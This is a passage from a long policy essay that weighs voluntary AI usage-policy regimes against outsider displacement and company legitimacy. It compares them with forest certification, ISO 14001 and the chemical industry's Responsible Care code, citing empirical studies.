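Coverage and displacement also affect each other. If the regime grows until c = 0.95, but the one remaining outsider serves displaced users as well as several did before, the rule prevents about 599 harms per 1,000 attempts. If that last outsider joins, blocked users have no other developer to turn to, and the figure rises to 900. The last developer, with 5% of the attempts, therefore accounts for about a third of the possible benefit. The calculation assumes that no one can still download an old open-weight model.

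The formula needs care when applied to weakest-link harms. Suppose ten people independently try to cause a catastrophe, each would certainly succeed without the rule, and the rule stops each with a probability of 44.1%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.441¹⁰, or more than 99.9%, so the rule barely reduces the risk. But if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success without the rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6% without the rule and 5.5% with it, a reduction of more than two-fifths. A single developer outside the regime therefore cancels the whole benefit only if someone is nearly certain to succeed with its model.

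### The value of delay

Supporters of voluntary regimes can reply that a refusal has some benefit even if outsiders later catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag between leading closed models and open-weight models at less than a year and shrinking. While the lag lasts, s is low for any harm that requires the newest capability.

Suppose only covered models can do some harmful task, people attempt it 1,000 times a month, and developers block 90% of the attempts. If outsiders match the capability after six months, the rule may prevent no harms after that, but it will already have prevented 5,400. Delay therefore has value for harms that happen continually, even without any further effort. If the leading models keep improving while the lag stays the same, each new capability brings another period of protection.

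A single catastrophe is different, because postponing it by six months is a much smaller gain than preventing it. Delay matters mainly if people use the time to make the attack harder, and repairing software, as in Project Glasswing, is the clearest case. Varian's analysis of attackers and defenders suggests that the attacker gives up if defence takes less effort than attack, relative to what is at stake. Otherwise the defender has to make the greatest possible effort indefinitely, so delay that leaves the relative effort unchanged only postpones the same contest.

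The lag must also be long enough to put defenses in place. A software company with enough staff can repair a flaw within weeks, although the low number of fixes on Anthropic's dashboard suggests that many lack the staff. Building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in public buildings would probably take longer than the whole lag.

How a developer creates the delay also matters. Under Glasswing, Anthropic held back a finished model, so its own research could continue. A pause in development uses up the developer's lead. If the joiners are six months ahead and stop for six months while outsiders continue at the same speed, the outsiders catch up, and the joiners can no longer delay anything by refusing requests. Anthropic can therefore argue against pausing unilaterally and still restrict who gets its newest models without contradicting itself.

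## The case that companies are the wrong authority for worldwide rules

If every capable developer adopted and followed the same rules, blocked users would have nowhere else to go, and the objection about outsiders would disappear. A third group of critics would find this more worrying than partial participation, because a few companies, most of them in one country, would then decide what everyone may do with AI. These critics argue that people abroad live under rules they had no part in making and can hardly contest. They also argue that a company never fully controls its worldwide reach, because its home government can use it.

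### The right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. They take ruling to mean issuing rules and trying to secure compliance through penalties for breaking them or benefits for keeping them. They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, but an AI developer also rules in this sense when it publishes a usage policy and closes the accounts of people who break it.

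They reject the simplest tests of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own people and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and because a weak country has little real choice about joining the WTO. Requiring a worldwide democracy would be unrealistic, since no global electorate exists. Their own test, the Complex Standard, requires the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. The institution must also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, perform about as well as any feasible alternative, and largely do what it claims to do. It must give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

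In their view, accountability requires a standard, information about whether the institution meets it, and someone able to penalize the institution if it does not. It also matters who holds that power. The World Bank has long answered closely to its biggest donor countries, which does little for the people its projects affect.

Lawyers derive similar demands from national administrative law, which typically requires an official body to hear the people it affects, give reasons and submit to review. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) trace the spread of these duties to international bodies and "cautiously suggest" including some private ones. National law usually treats a private rule-maker as a club, but they point out that such clubs often have more power internationally, where public institutions are missing. Some of these bodies have accepted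 the duties. The World Anti-Doping Agency gives accused athletes a hearing, and a separate court of arbitration can review the outcome. The Forest Stewardship Council faces the same demands, according to *Global Governance as Administration* (2005).

Only some companies with terms of service need a court of appeal. Schramm (2026), in *Infrastructural Ordering*, includes those whose systems others depend on in several areas of life and cannot easily replace, and whose technical design limits what those others can do. An online shop does not qualify if its customers can go elsewhere. The satellite network Starlink qualified in autumn 2022, when Ukrainian forces preparing to attack Russian positions in Crimea found that they had no connection in some areas. Its controlling owner, Elon Musk, later said that he had declined to switch the service on there, rather than switching it off. Either way,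 he made the decision alone, without consulting a government. Schramm thinks AI models approach this status when others cannot act without continued access to them.

### Testing a usage policy

Anthropic could answer that its users have agreed to the rules. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), anyone who uses the service accepts the terms, including the usage policy. Buchanan and Keohane accept that people who join a club have reason to follow even the rules they dislike, but consent counts for little unless it is substantially voluntary. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that users tend not to read such terms. People affected by Claude without using it, such as a loan applicant whom a bank assesses with it, have not agreed to the rules.

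Anthropic does poorly on participation. It emails customers when it changes the usage policy, but the policy has no procedure for commenting on a draft. There is precedent for inviting comments. Central bankers on the Basel Committee did so for their rules on bank capital, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, does so in some of its work. Customers have some informal influence. For example, Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on political content in 2025 after hearing from users. People who are not customers have less. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, calls each military AI contract a governance decision and argues that affected populations and their governments have no formal way to contest the terms.

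Anthropic does better at giving reasons for its rules. It explained its 2025 rules on hacking by citing the new abilities of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer, and its 2026 rules on deceptive campaigns by describing the misuse it had found. But these reasons are for general rules, and the usage policy does not promise an explanation to someone who loses an account.

People abroad have some recourse, because banned users can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3.3% in the previous half-year, when Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became readier to correct them. If the same share of unappealed bans were wrong,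 Anthropic would have banned more than a million accounts by mistake, but the true number is probably far lower because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. Anthropic does not break down its totals by country or rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes more mistakes in, say, Swahili than in English.

The UN Security Council once had no general procedure for people to contest being put on a sanctions list. Three Swedish citizens challenged their listing in a European court. The court denied them provisional relief, but the Council's sanctions committee soon removed two of them and set up a general procedure. Under that procedure, a listed person still had to persuade a government to take up the case. A user whom Anthropic bans can appeal directly, without a government's help. But Anthropic decides the appeal itself, and the user can challenge only the ban, since no independent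 body reviews the rule behind it.

Companies' claim to set worldwide rules is weakest on accountability. Customers can leave, investors can sell their shares, and the home government can pass laws, but a person in Peru who never had an account can do none of these things. Europeans are better placed because the EU can fine developers and requires Anthropic to report on how it handles complaints about some features of its chatbot. These protections come from law rather than from the companies, which supports the critics' case. ECNL (2025), a European civil-society organisation, wants companies to work from human rights law, which applies across borders and includes a right to a remedy. But that law binds states, so companies would be adopting it by choice.

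A company can also rewrite the standard by which others judge it. Just Security, an online law journal, accuses technology companies of not following their own stated principles, and cites Anthropic's removal in February 2026 of a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution loses integrity when its conduct departs badly from its professed rules. Anthropic removed the pledge rather than breaking it, but outsiders can do little to enforce a promise that the company can cancel.

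### How a home government can use a company's position

A company could correct all of these faults if it were willing, but the second argument concerns a power that consultation cannot remove. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new participants prefer to join where most others already are. The hubs then become hard to replace. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted to replace slow and insecure telex messages, but they also unintentionally gave governments a means of coercion.

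Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can obtain the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch every cell. It can also cut an adversary off from the hub or penalise those who use it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A state can monitor other countries through a network hub, or cut them off from it, only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel the company running it. Together, the United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT and exclude a country from it. For internet services, Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could obtain information without its allies' consent but had no institutions for demanding that companies cut off another state.

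Closed models fit the theory well in one respect. To watch foreign users or cut them off, a government would need the same identity checks, logs and account closures that a developer uses to enforce its policy. Anthropic says it answers governments' requests for data in accordance with applicable law, and publishes regular reports on them. The US directive of June 2026 suggests that Washington is less constrained in cutting off foreign users than it was in 2019.

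Anthropic made a version of this argument when it barred Chinese-controlled customers, partly because their government could compel them to share data. A hospital in Brazil could reason the same way about an American developer. The two cases are not equal, because American companies can fight their government in independent courts, but those courts protect foreign customers only as far as American law does. Democratic control in the developer's home country does not solve this either because, as Buchanan and Keohane note, democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect everyone else's interests. Tighter control by Congress could therefore make a developer more accountable to Americans and less accountable to Brazilians.

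AI also fits the theory less well because a software firm can replace Claude with another model without persuading anyone else to switch, whereas a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers and no shared network from their argument. A home government's power over foreign users of AI therefore depends mostly on how far ahead its companies are, and using that power encourages people to escape it. When Britain dominated the world's submarine cables before the First World War, Germany worked on wireless. A country that fears losing access to AI can adopt open-weight models, which no foreign government can withdraw. Developers outside a voluntary regime may therefore weaken its protection against misuse while protecting foreigners against Washington.

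### Where the replies work

Defenders of company rules can say that dissatisfied customers are free to leave. This is a good answer for someone who wants help with an essay, because several companies offer comparable models. It is a poor answer for an organisation that needs a capability only one developer has, and it does not apply to people who are subject to a customer's decisions without being customers themselves. It is also in tension with the argument that company rules fill a gap in the law, because a rule that people can easily escape does little harm to their freedom but also does not stop those determined to avoid it.

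A company's rules may also protect people from their own government. Anthropic forbids using Claude to identify content for a government to censor, to track people without their consent, or to recognise faces. A repressive state can complain that it never agreed to these rules, but in Buchanan and Keohane's view such a state has little legitimacy. Its objection is not evidence that the rules wrong its citizens.

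The same policy covers governments with a better claim to decide for themselves. Nobody may use Claude to recommend whether a prisoner should get early release. A justice ministry whose elected parliament had approved such a tool would face the same ban as a dictator's, unless Anthropic granted it a special government contract. Anthropic therefore decides which governments deserve an exception, although it does not overrule the parliament, since the ministry can look for another supplier. The policy also protects people less securely from Anthropic's home government than from foreign ones. Citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) predicts that commercial and national security pressure will erode such limits.

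Companies can also make their rules more open to challenge. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help write principles for a model. The exercise showed that consultation is practicable, but all the participants were American, so it did little for the rest of the world. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* sets a higher standard, under which a system must respond to public challenges as well as allow them. A company could meet it by publishing drafts, replying to comments and setting up an outside appeal body. These steps would correct mistakes and bring in neglected interests, but they would not stop a home government from giving the company an order.

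The strongest defence of company rules is that many places would otherwise have no rule at all. Buchanan and Keohane allow an institution to fall short of their standard if nothing better is feasible, life without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and the will to improve. Mueller (2026) makes a related case for private technical standards as a "second-best" where ideal governance is out of reach, partly because they adapt quickly and work across borders. This defence is convincing for refusing help with biological weapons, since hardly anyone wants a company to supply it while legislators deliberate. It is much weaker for Anthropic's worldwide ban on erotic fiction, because adults in many countries may lawfully write it and doing so with Claude would cause no serious harm. It is also weaker where a public regulator already has power over the developers, as in the EU. And it assumes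 that the people a company refuses do not all get the same help elsewhere.

### Five questions that divide the three views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much say people should have in rules that protect them. The rest depends on facts, and mainly on the answers to five questions:

1. **Do private regimes change conduct?** If members only promise what they would have done anyway, company rules fill no gap, and their lack of democratic authority matters less.
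2. **How much AI do the regimes cover?** Wide coverage prevents more harm, but it also leaves people who object to the rules with fewer alternatives.
3. **Do blocked users move to outsiders?** The second view needs most of the dangerous ones to move and succeed. For people with legitimate needs, an easy move is a safeguard against bad rules.
4. **Do commitments last when competitors stay out?** A rule that its author drops under pressure may buy time, but governments cannot safely rely on it in place of law.
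5. **Who can overrule the companies?** If only the home government can, foreign users depend on a state in which they have no vote, whatever the company has promised them.

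## Forest certification: what it covered and what it changed

The effect of private regimes on conduct is easier to judge in forestry than in AI. Forest certification is more than thirty years old, and satellites record where trees disappear, so economists can compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones. Certification also began after governments had failed to agree on a common rule, a problem familiar from AI policy.

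### How the Forest Stewardship Council began

Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, many rich countries wanted a binding treaty on forests. Richer and poorer countries could not agree on finance and technology for protecting forests, and the summit produced only a voluntary statement of principles. WWF and other environmental groups then turned to the companies that bought and sold timber. In 1993, after 18 months of consultation in ten countries, they founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit now based in Bonn.

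FSC has around 1,200 members, including WWF and IKEA. They vote in an environmental, a social and an economic chamber, and FSC weights the votes so that richer and poorer countries' members each hold half. People in poorer countries therefore have a formal say in FSC's rules, but not in an AI company's usage policy.

### From the standard to the shop shelf

FSC's standard has ten principles, on matters such as obeying the law, workers' conditions, indigenous peoples' rights and forest monitoring. More than two dozen countries have national versions that adapt the principles to local conditions. Independent certifiers carry out the inspections, and a separate accreditation body checks the certifiers.

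A forest owner who wants a certificate asks a certifier for an audit. The auditors issue corrective action requests, which list what the owner must change. Once the owner meets the conditions, the certifier issues a five-year certificate, inspects the forest every year, and can withdraw the certificate if the owner does not correct faults.

Firms that process or trade certified wood need their own certificates for what FSC calls the chain of custody. A sawmill and the furniture maker that buys from it must both keep certified wood apart from other wood or account for what they mix in. The label on a table therefore depends on records that lead back to the forest.

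The pressure to join comes from buyers. In 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics ran an advertisement in the New York Times urging Americans to buy Chilean timber only if it was FSC-certified. The retailer Home Depot then helped arrange talks between environmental groups and Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 the companies promised not to clear natural forest on their land, in an agreement called the Joint Solutions Project.

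The political scientist Benjamin Cashore calls schemes such as forest certification non-state market-driven governance. They are voluntary but get their authority from markets, because a producer that refuses to comply may lose customers and one that complies may get a better price (Heilmayr and Lambin 2016, *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*). This eases the prisoner's dilemma that Abbott and Snidal describe, but only for producers whose buyers care about certification, because those producers can recover some of what they spend on better forestry.

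### The forest owners' rival scheme

European forest owners and managers set up a competing scheme in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). They wanted rules that suited private landowners, many of them with small forests. FSC starts from one international standard, whereas PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its benchmarks. Greenpeace and other critics say this permits weak safeguards, especially where the forest industry strongly influences the national scheme.

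In Chile, the main forestry trade association and several quasi-governmental agencies developed a scheme called CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. They left environmental groups out of the drafting, and an early outside assessment found the scheme's protection of natural forests weak. But the final standard for plantations clearly limited the conversion of natural forest, and Heilmayr and Lambin think competition from FSC may have made it stricter. The companies Arauco and CMPC had backed CERTFOR as an alternative to FSC, but they also sought FSC certificates after environmental groups kept criticising CERTFOR.

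In Britain, Switzerland and Norway, FSC and PEFC now use the same forest management standard. It is harder to tell whether competition weakened FSC. FSC lets manufacturers mix certified wood with some kinds of uncertified wood, which makes the label easier to use, but either competition from PEFC or a shortage of certified timber could explain that rule. In Chile, FSC's standard remained the stricter of the two because it also restricted certificates for plantations that companies had created by clearing natural forest.

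### Where the certified forests are

FSC certificates covered more than 198 million hectares in 83 countries in 2018 (Panlasigui, Rico-Straffon and colleagues, 2018, *Impacts of certification, uncertified concessions, and protected areas on forest loss*). PEFC reports more than 280 million hectares. The two totals add up to about 12% of the world's roughly 4 billion hectares of forest, but some forests hold both certificates, so the true share is closer to 10%. FSC's area has probably shrunk since 2018, because it stopped accepting wood from Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

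Concern about tropical deforestation was a main reason for founding FSC, but most of the forest it certifies is outside the tropics. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) reports that FSC had certified about 28 million hectares in developing countries in 2014. FSC's worldwide total was 165 million hectares in 2012 and 198 million in 2018, so developing countries had roughly a sixth of it. The tropical share was smaller, because some developing countries are not tropical.

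A similar gap exists within countries. Of the 64 certified Mexican forests that Blackman and colleagues studied, 44 were in northern and central states. Sampled forests in those states lost about 0.03% of their area a year, compared with 0.29% in the south and the Yucatán peninsula. In Cameroon, the region around the port of Douala lost forest fastest and had no FSC-certified logging concessions.

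Part of the reason is that certification reaches people who sell timber to distant buyers. Farmers who burn trees to plant crops and ranchers who clear land for cattle have no timber customers to lose. Certification is also cheap for owners who already manage their forests well, while owners who make money by clearing would have to give up that income.

### What certification changed

Comparing certified forests with all others is misleading, because careful owners are more likely to join. Comparisons of companies with and without ISO certification have the same problem. In Cameroon, certified logging concessions lost 0.21% of their forest between 2000 and 2013, while uncertified ones lost 0.44%. Certification may not account for the whole difference, because the concessions also differed in their distance from roads and towns.

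Economists deal with this by matching certified forests with similar uncertified ones and comparing how each group changed over time. Suppose annual loss falls from 3% to 2% in certified forests and from 3% to 2.5% in the matched forests. Economists would attribute half a percentage point of the fall to certification, since the rest would probably have happened anyway. The method cannot correct for an unmeasured change that affects only one group.

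In Chile, timber companies were clearing natural forest to plant pine and eucalyptus. Heilmayr and Lambin compared company-owned properties under FSC, CERTFOR, the Joint Solutions Project, some combination of these, or none. They measured how fast the companies converted natural forest in 1986–2001 and in 2001–2011. Overall, the schemes reduced the annual rate of conversion on participating properties by 2–23%. FSC certification alone reduced the annual rate the most, by 0.87 percentage points, compared with 0.51 for the Joint Solutions Project alone. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect, and joining several schemes brought no clear extra benefit.

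All three schemes forbade conversion outright, so a 2–23% reduction means many participants kept clearing. The estimate may be somewhat low, because the second period includes years before the schemes began. However, the combined result was no longer statistically significant when Heilmayr and Lambin accounted for owners tending to manage their properties alike. They estimate that the schemes saved about 3,800 hectares, while companies in the sample converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years.

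The study also tested whether participants' restraint had pushed clearing onto neighbouring land. If it had, uncertified land near participating properties should have lost forest faster than uncertified land more than four kilometres away. The rates were about the same. But the test would miss displacement caused by buyers turning to cheaper timber, which they could get from another part of Chile or from abroad.

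In Mexico, Blackman and colleagues found no detectable effect on deforestation. They followed 3,010 forests from 2001 to 2012, including the 64 that held an FSC certificate at some point, and looked for effects before certification, during it and several years later. They reached the same result in the 2018 journal version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*

The Mexican study could have missed a modest effect. In one of its main comparisons, certified forests lost 0.03 percentage points more per year than their matches, with a standard error of the same size. Relative to the average loss of 0.11% a year, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about 80%, which includes the whole 2–23% range of reductions from Chile.

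Audit records from Mexico give another reason to expect little change. In *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014) reviewed 1,162 corrective action requests to 35 certified forests. Most dealt with minor procedural matters, and they concerned social, economic and legal issues more than changes on the ground. Records from elsewhere are more encouraging. In a review of 129 certified operations in 21 countries, cited in the 2015 paper, most requests required real changes in the forest.

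In the Congo Basin studies, the estimated effect of FSC certification depends heavily on the comparison group. Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020), in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation*, studied logging concessions in Cameroon, Congo, Gabon and the Central African Republic between 2000 and 2010. Concessions with FSC certificates lost 48% less forest than similar ones without a government-approved management plan. But national law requires such a plan, and companies need one before they can apply for FSC certification. The study found no significant difference between FSC concessions and those that had only an approved plan.

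The plans themselves seem to have helped, though slowly. Concessions whose plans the government approved between 2000 and 2005 lost 74% less forest over the decade than concessions without plans, while plans approved later had no significant effect by 2010. The benefit was greatest near villages and recently cleared land, which would fit with companies no longer logging the same areas repeatedly and closing old logging roads.

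Panlasigui and colleagues found much the same in Cameroon alone. Once they controlled for location and year, forest loss did not differ significantly between certified and uncertified concessions. National parks did not significantly reduce forest loss either.

### Why the results differ

Certification can prevent only the loss that would otherwise happen. The Chilean properties were converting 2.35% of their natural forest a year in the first period, while the uncertified concessions in Cameroon lost less than half a percent over 13 years. Even a rule that stopped all clearing in the Cameroonian concessions would have saved very little forest.

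In Chile, the companies that joined certification schemes were also the ones clearing forest, so they could stop by changing their own plans. In Cameroon, much of the pressure on forests comes from roads, towns and farming, and a logging company can only control access to its land.

It also mattered which forests were recruited. Early promoters in Mexico looked for forests that were already well managed. In Chile, campaigners targeted the largest companies, and participating properties had been losing forest at more than twice the average rate for central Chile. The Chilean companies also sold to American retailers that could hurt their sales, while certification in southern Mexico depended more on subsidies. Mexican forests have received at least 100 certificates since 1996, but most have lapsed.

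All of these studies measure clearing, which satellites can see. A logger in Cameroon typically takes less than one tree per hectare, and more careful logging may protect wildlife and young trees without changing the satellite images. Certification may therefore have benefits that these studies don't measure. Workers may benefit as well. Panlasigui and colleagues cite field studies in central Africa that found social improvements and less damage from logging roads.

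### Import laws and the local state

An importer whose customers want the cheapest wood is under no pressure from them to buy certified timber. The United States addressed part of this problem in 2008, when Congress extended the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law, to ban trade in illegally harvested wood, including wood from abroad. The EU followed in 2010 with a Timber Regulation that also requires importers to assess the risk that their timber is illegal. A certificate helps importers show that they took care, but does not exempt them from the law.

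Both laws judge timber by the rules of the country where it grew, so wood is legal even if it comes from a forest that the government allowed someone to destroy. The EU's deforestation regulation of 2023 goes further and bars products from land cleared after 31 December 2020, even if the clearing was lawful. It also covers beef, soy, palm oil, cocoa, coffee and rubber, so it affects farmers and ranchers whom forest certification does not cover. But EU legislators have postponed its start more than once, and exporters can sell elsewhere. Panlasigui and colleagues note that Asian markets were set to take most of the region's increased timber production.

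The sociologist Tim Bartley argues in *Rules without Rights* (2018) that private rules cannot bypass the state where a company operates. In the forests and factories he studied in Indonesia and China, domestic politics reshaped global standards, because local law and officials largely determine who owns the land and whether people can complain. The Congo Basin results support his argument, since FSC certification had no detectable effect beyond that of a plan the state already required. In Mexico, regulators promoted certification partly to make up for their lack of staff and money, and deforestation did not measurably change.

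In Chile, certification schemes restricted forest clearing before the native forest law was adopted in 2007, after 15 years in parliament. But according to *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses*, certification did not resolve long-standing conflicts over indigenous land claims and workers' rights.

### What carries over to AI

A hospital or bank could refuse to buy AI services that lack an independent certificate, much as Home Depot put pressure on its timber suppliers. That could influence developers outside a voluntary regime if they want those customers. It would work best for harms that buyers want to avoid, such as a lending tool that rejects applicants unfairly, because someone who wants ransomware will not look for a certificate.

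AI developers could also be audited, but with the same main weakness as in forestry, that the careful ones will probably volunteer first. Publishing the equivalent of corrective action requests would help outsiders tell whether an audit led a developer to change anything or confirmed what it was already doing. Developers may also back an easier scheme of their own. Chile's experience suggests that this need not undermine the stricter scheme, as long as campaigners and large buyers know the difference between the labels.

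Chain-of-custody checks do not carry over to copied AI models. A sawmill that buys 100 cubic metres of certified timber cannot sell 150 as certified without leaving a discrepancy in its books. Copying an open-weight model does not use up the original, so it leaves no such discrepancy for an auditor to find. Companies that do not adopt the rules can also undo more of the benefit in AI than in forestry, because they can serve the users whom other developers refuse, whereas a company that clears an uncertified forest leaves the certified ones standing.

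## ISO standards and industry codes: who joins and whether conduct improves

Forest certifiers check what an owner does to the land, but many industrial standards cover only how a company organises itself to deal with a problem and let the company decide how much of the problem to remove. Several AI developers now hold certificates of this kind. Studies of two older schemes of this type, one for environmental management in any industry and one for American chemical companies, reached different conclusions.

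### What an ISO certificate certifies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body in Geneva that brings together national standards institutions. In 1996 it launched ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. To get a certificate, a factory reviews its environmental practices, carries out an action plan, assigns responsibilities, and plans how to correct problems. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, point out that a factory with a poor legal record may join, and that factories need not show any improvement in their compliance with the law.

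A factory with ISO 14001 certification can pollute more than one without it. For example, a certified paint factory might release 40 tonnes of solvent a year, with a target of 39 and good records of its progress, while a factory of the same size that has never applied for a certificate releases 20 tonnes. The certified factory could still fly an ISO 14001 flag, as one American plant does, and the other could not.

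A factory may audit itself and declare that it meets the standard, but ISO, which does no inspections itself, encourages it to hire an outside auditor, who returns every year. Setting up the system and getting the first audit costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the average for large sites at about $1 million. Since the factory chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who refuses too many certificates risks losing clients.

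Many factories join because a customer insists. Ford requires its suppliers to get certified, and *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) reports that the American car industry demands it of direct suppliers and of those suppliers' own suppliers, many of them abroad. The number of certified sites rose from about 36,000 in 2001 to 250,000 in 155 countries by 2010. *Racing to the Bottom* (Prakash and Potoski 2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. This resembles the Brussels effect, except that the requirement comes from buyers' contracts instead of law.

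### Paying for a shared reputation

Potoski and Prakash explain membership with club theory, which the economist James Buchanan set out in 1965. A golf course can serve many people at once, but its owner can keep out anyone who does not pay. Members of a voluntary programme share its reputation in a similar way. One member's use of the label takes nothing from another's, and non-members cannot use it. Members contribute mainly by doing the work that the programme requires, which gives the public cleaner air.

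Suppose meeting a standard costs a factory $100,000 a year and the label brings it $150,000 in orders and goodwill. The factory joins, although it would not have done the work without the label. It would gain more by keeping the label and skipping the work. If enough members do that and buyers find out, the label's value may fall to $80,000. The honest members then leave first, because only they are paying $100,000 for it. A club therefore needs what Potoski and Prakash call "swords", meaning outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. ISO 14001 requires audits, but in 2005 they found no apparent way for it to punish members who fell short.

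Strict clubs also attract fewer members. If a mild standard gets 1,000 factories to cut 2 tonnes of pollution each, and a strict one gets 100 factories to cut 10 tonnes each, the mild standard cuts twice as much in total. The same tradeoff applies to a voluntary safety regime for AI, where stricter rules may block more harmful requests at each member company but lead fewer companies to join.

Once nearly every firm has joined a club, membership no longer marks a firm as better than average. The club can then attract the remaining firms only if customers or investors punish them for staying out. Potoski and Prakash think investors in chemical companies may do this, penalising firms that don't join without rewarding those that do.

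### ISO 14001 and compliance with the law

Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air laws, 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, while those that had always or never complied in 1995 and 1996 were only about half as likely.

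Because facilities that join differ from those that don't, Potoski and Prakash used a two-step model. The first step predicts which facilities join from their past compliance, size, inspections, emissions and surroundings. The second estimates how joining affects later compliance, after accounting for the choice to join. They found that certification cut the time facilities spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

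Nearly all of that effect comes from the model. The simple averages Potoski and Prakash give are 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a gap of about four days a year. Even those figures are doubtful, because they also give 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which should be close to 12.5% since uncertified facilities made up 96% of it. The model also assumes that a facility's emissions affect its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than quantities.

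Regulators decide which facilities count as out of compliance, and they may treat certified ones more leniently, a possibility Potoski and Prakash raise in their 2013 review. The model includes inspections from 1995 and 1996 but none from the years after certification, so some of the 25 days could be due to leniency. The review also cites studies from the United States, Japan, Turkey, Israel and India in which certified sites improved their environmental performance only modestly. The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the 2005 estimate suggests.

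Country-level data can test the claim that private rules fill gaps in the law. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, compared pollution in 159 countries from 1991 to 2005. Certification reduced sulphur dioxide where environmental regulation was weak and had no effect where it was strict. In the 73 countries where they could measure water pollution, they found no reduction under either kind of regulation. They argue that companies concentrate on pollution that people can see. An AI developer with the same incentive would work harder on offensive chatbot answers, which users post online, than on misuse that leaves no public trace.

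### The chemical industry's code

The American chemical industry wrote its own code, Responsible Care, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, adopted the code and required every member to follow it.

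King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a company could in principle have complied by saving office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the industry association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of sanctions, since it often limits how far competitors may punish each other.

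King and Lenox could test the code because federal law requires plants above a certain size to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belong to any such scheme. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

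Firms that joined the code were larger and better known than other firms. They also polluted more than comparable firms and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. After 1990 they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models more slowly. When King and Lenox compared firms only with their own earlier records, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant, so they are more confident that the code did not help than that it did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members kept to their old pace.

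King and Lenox read this as opportunism. A dirty company can hide behind a label that makes all members look alike, and can point to the code if it is sued after an accident. Their data give better support for the idea that members took advantage of this protection than for the idea that dirty companies joined to get it. The association already existed in 1989 and imposed the code on everyone in it, so companies that were members in 1990 may have joined for other reasons. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed in afterwards or that clean ones left. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

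King and Lenox give a contrasting case, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members, and regulation reduced competition between them. The Institute could also turn to the federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that a code probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers or the press.

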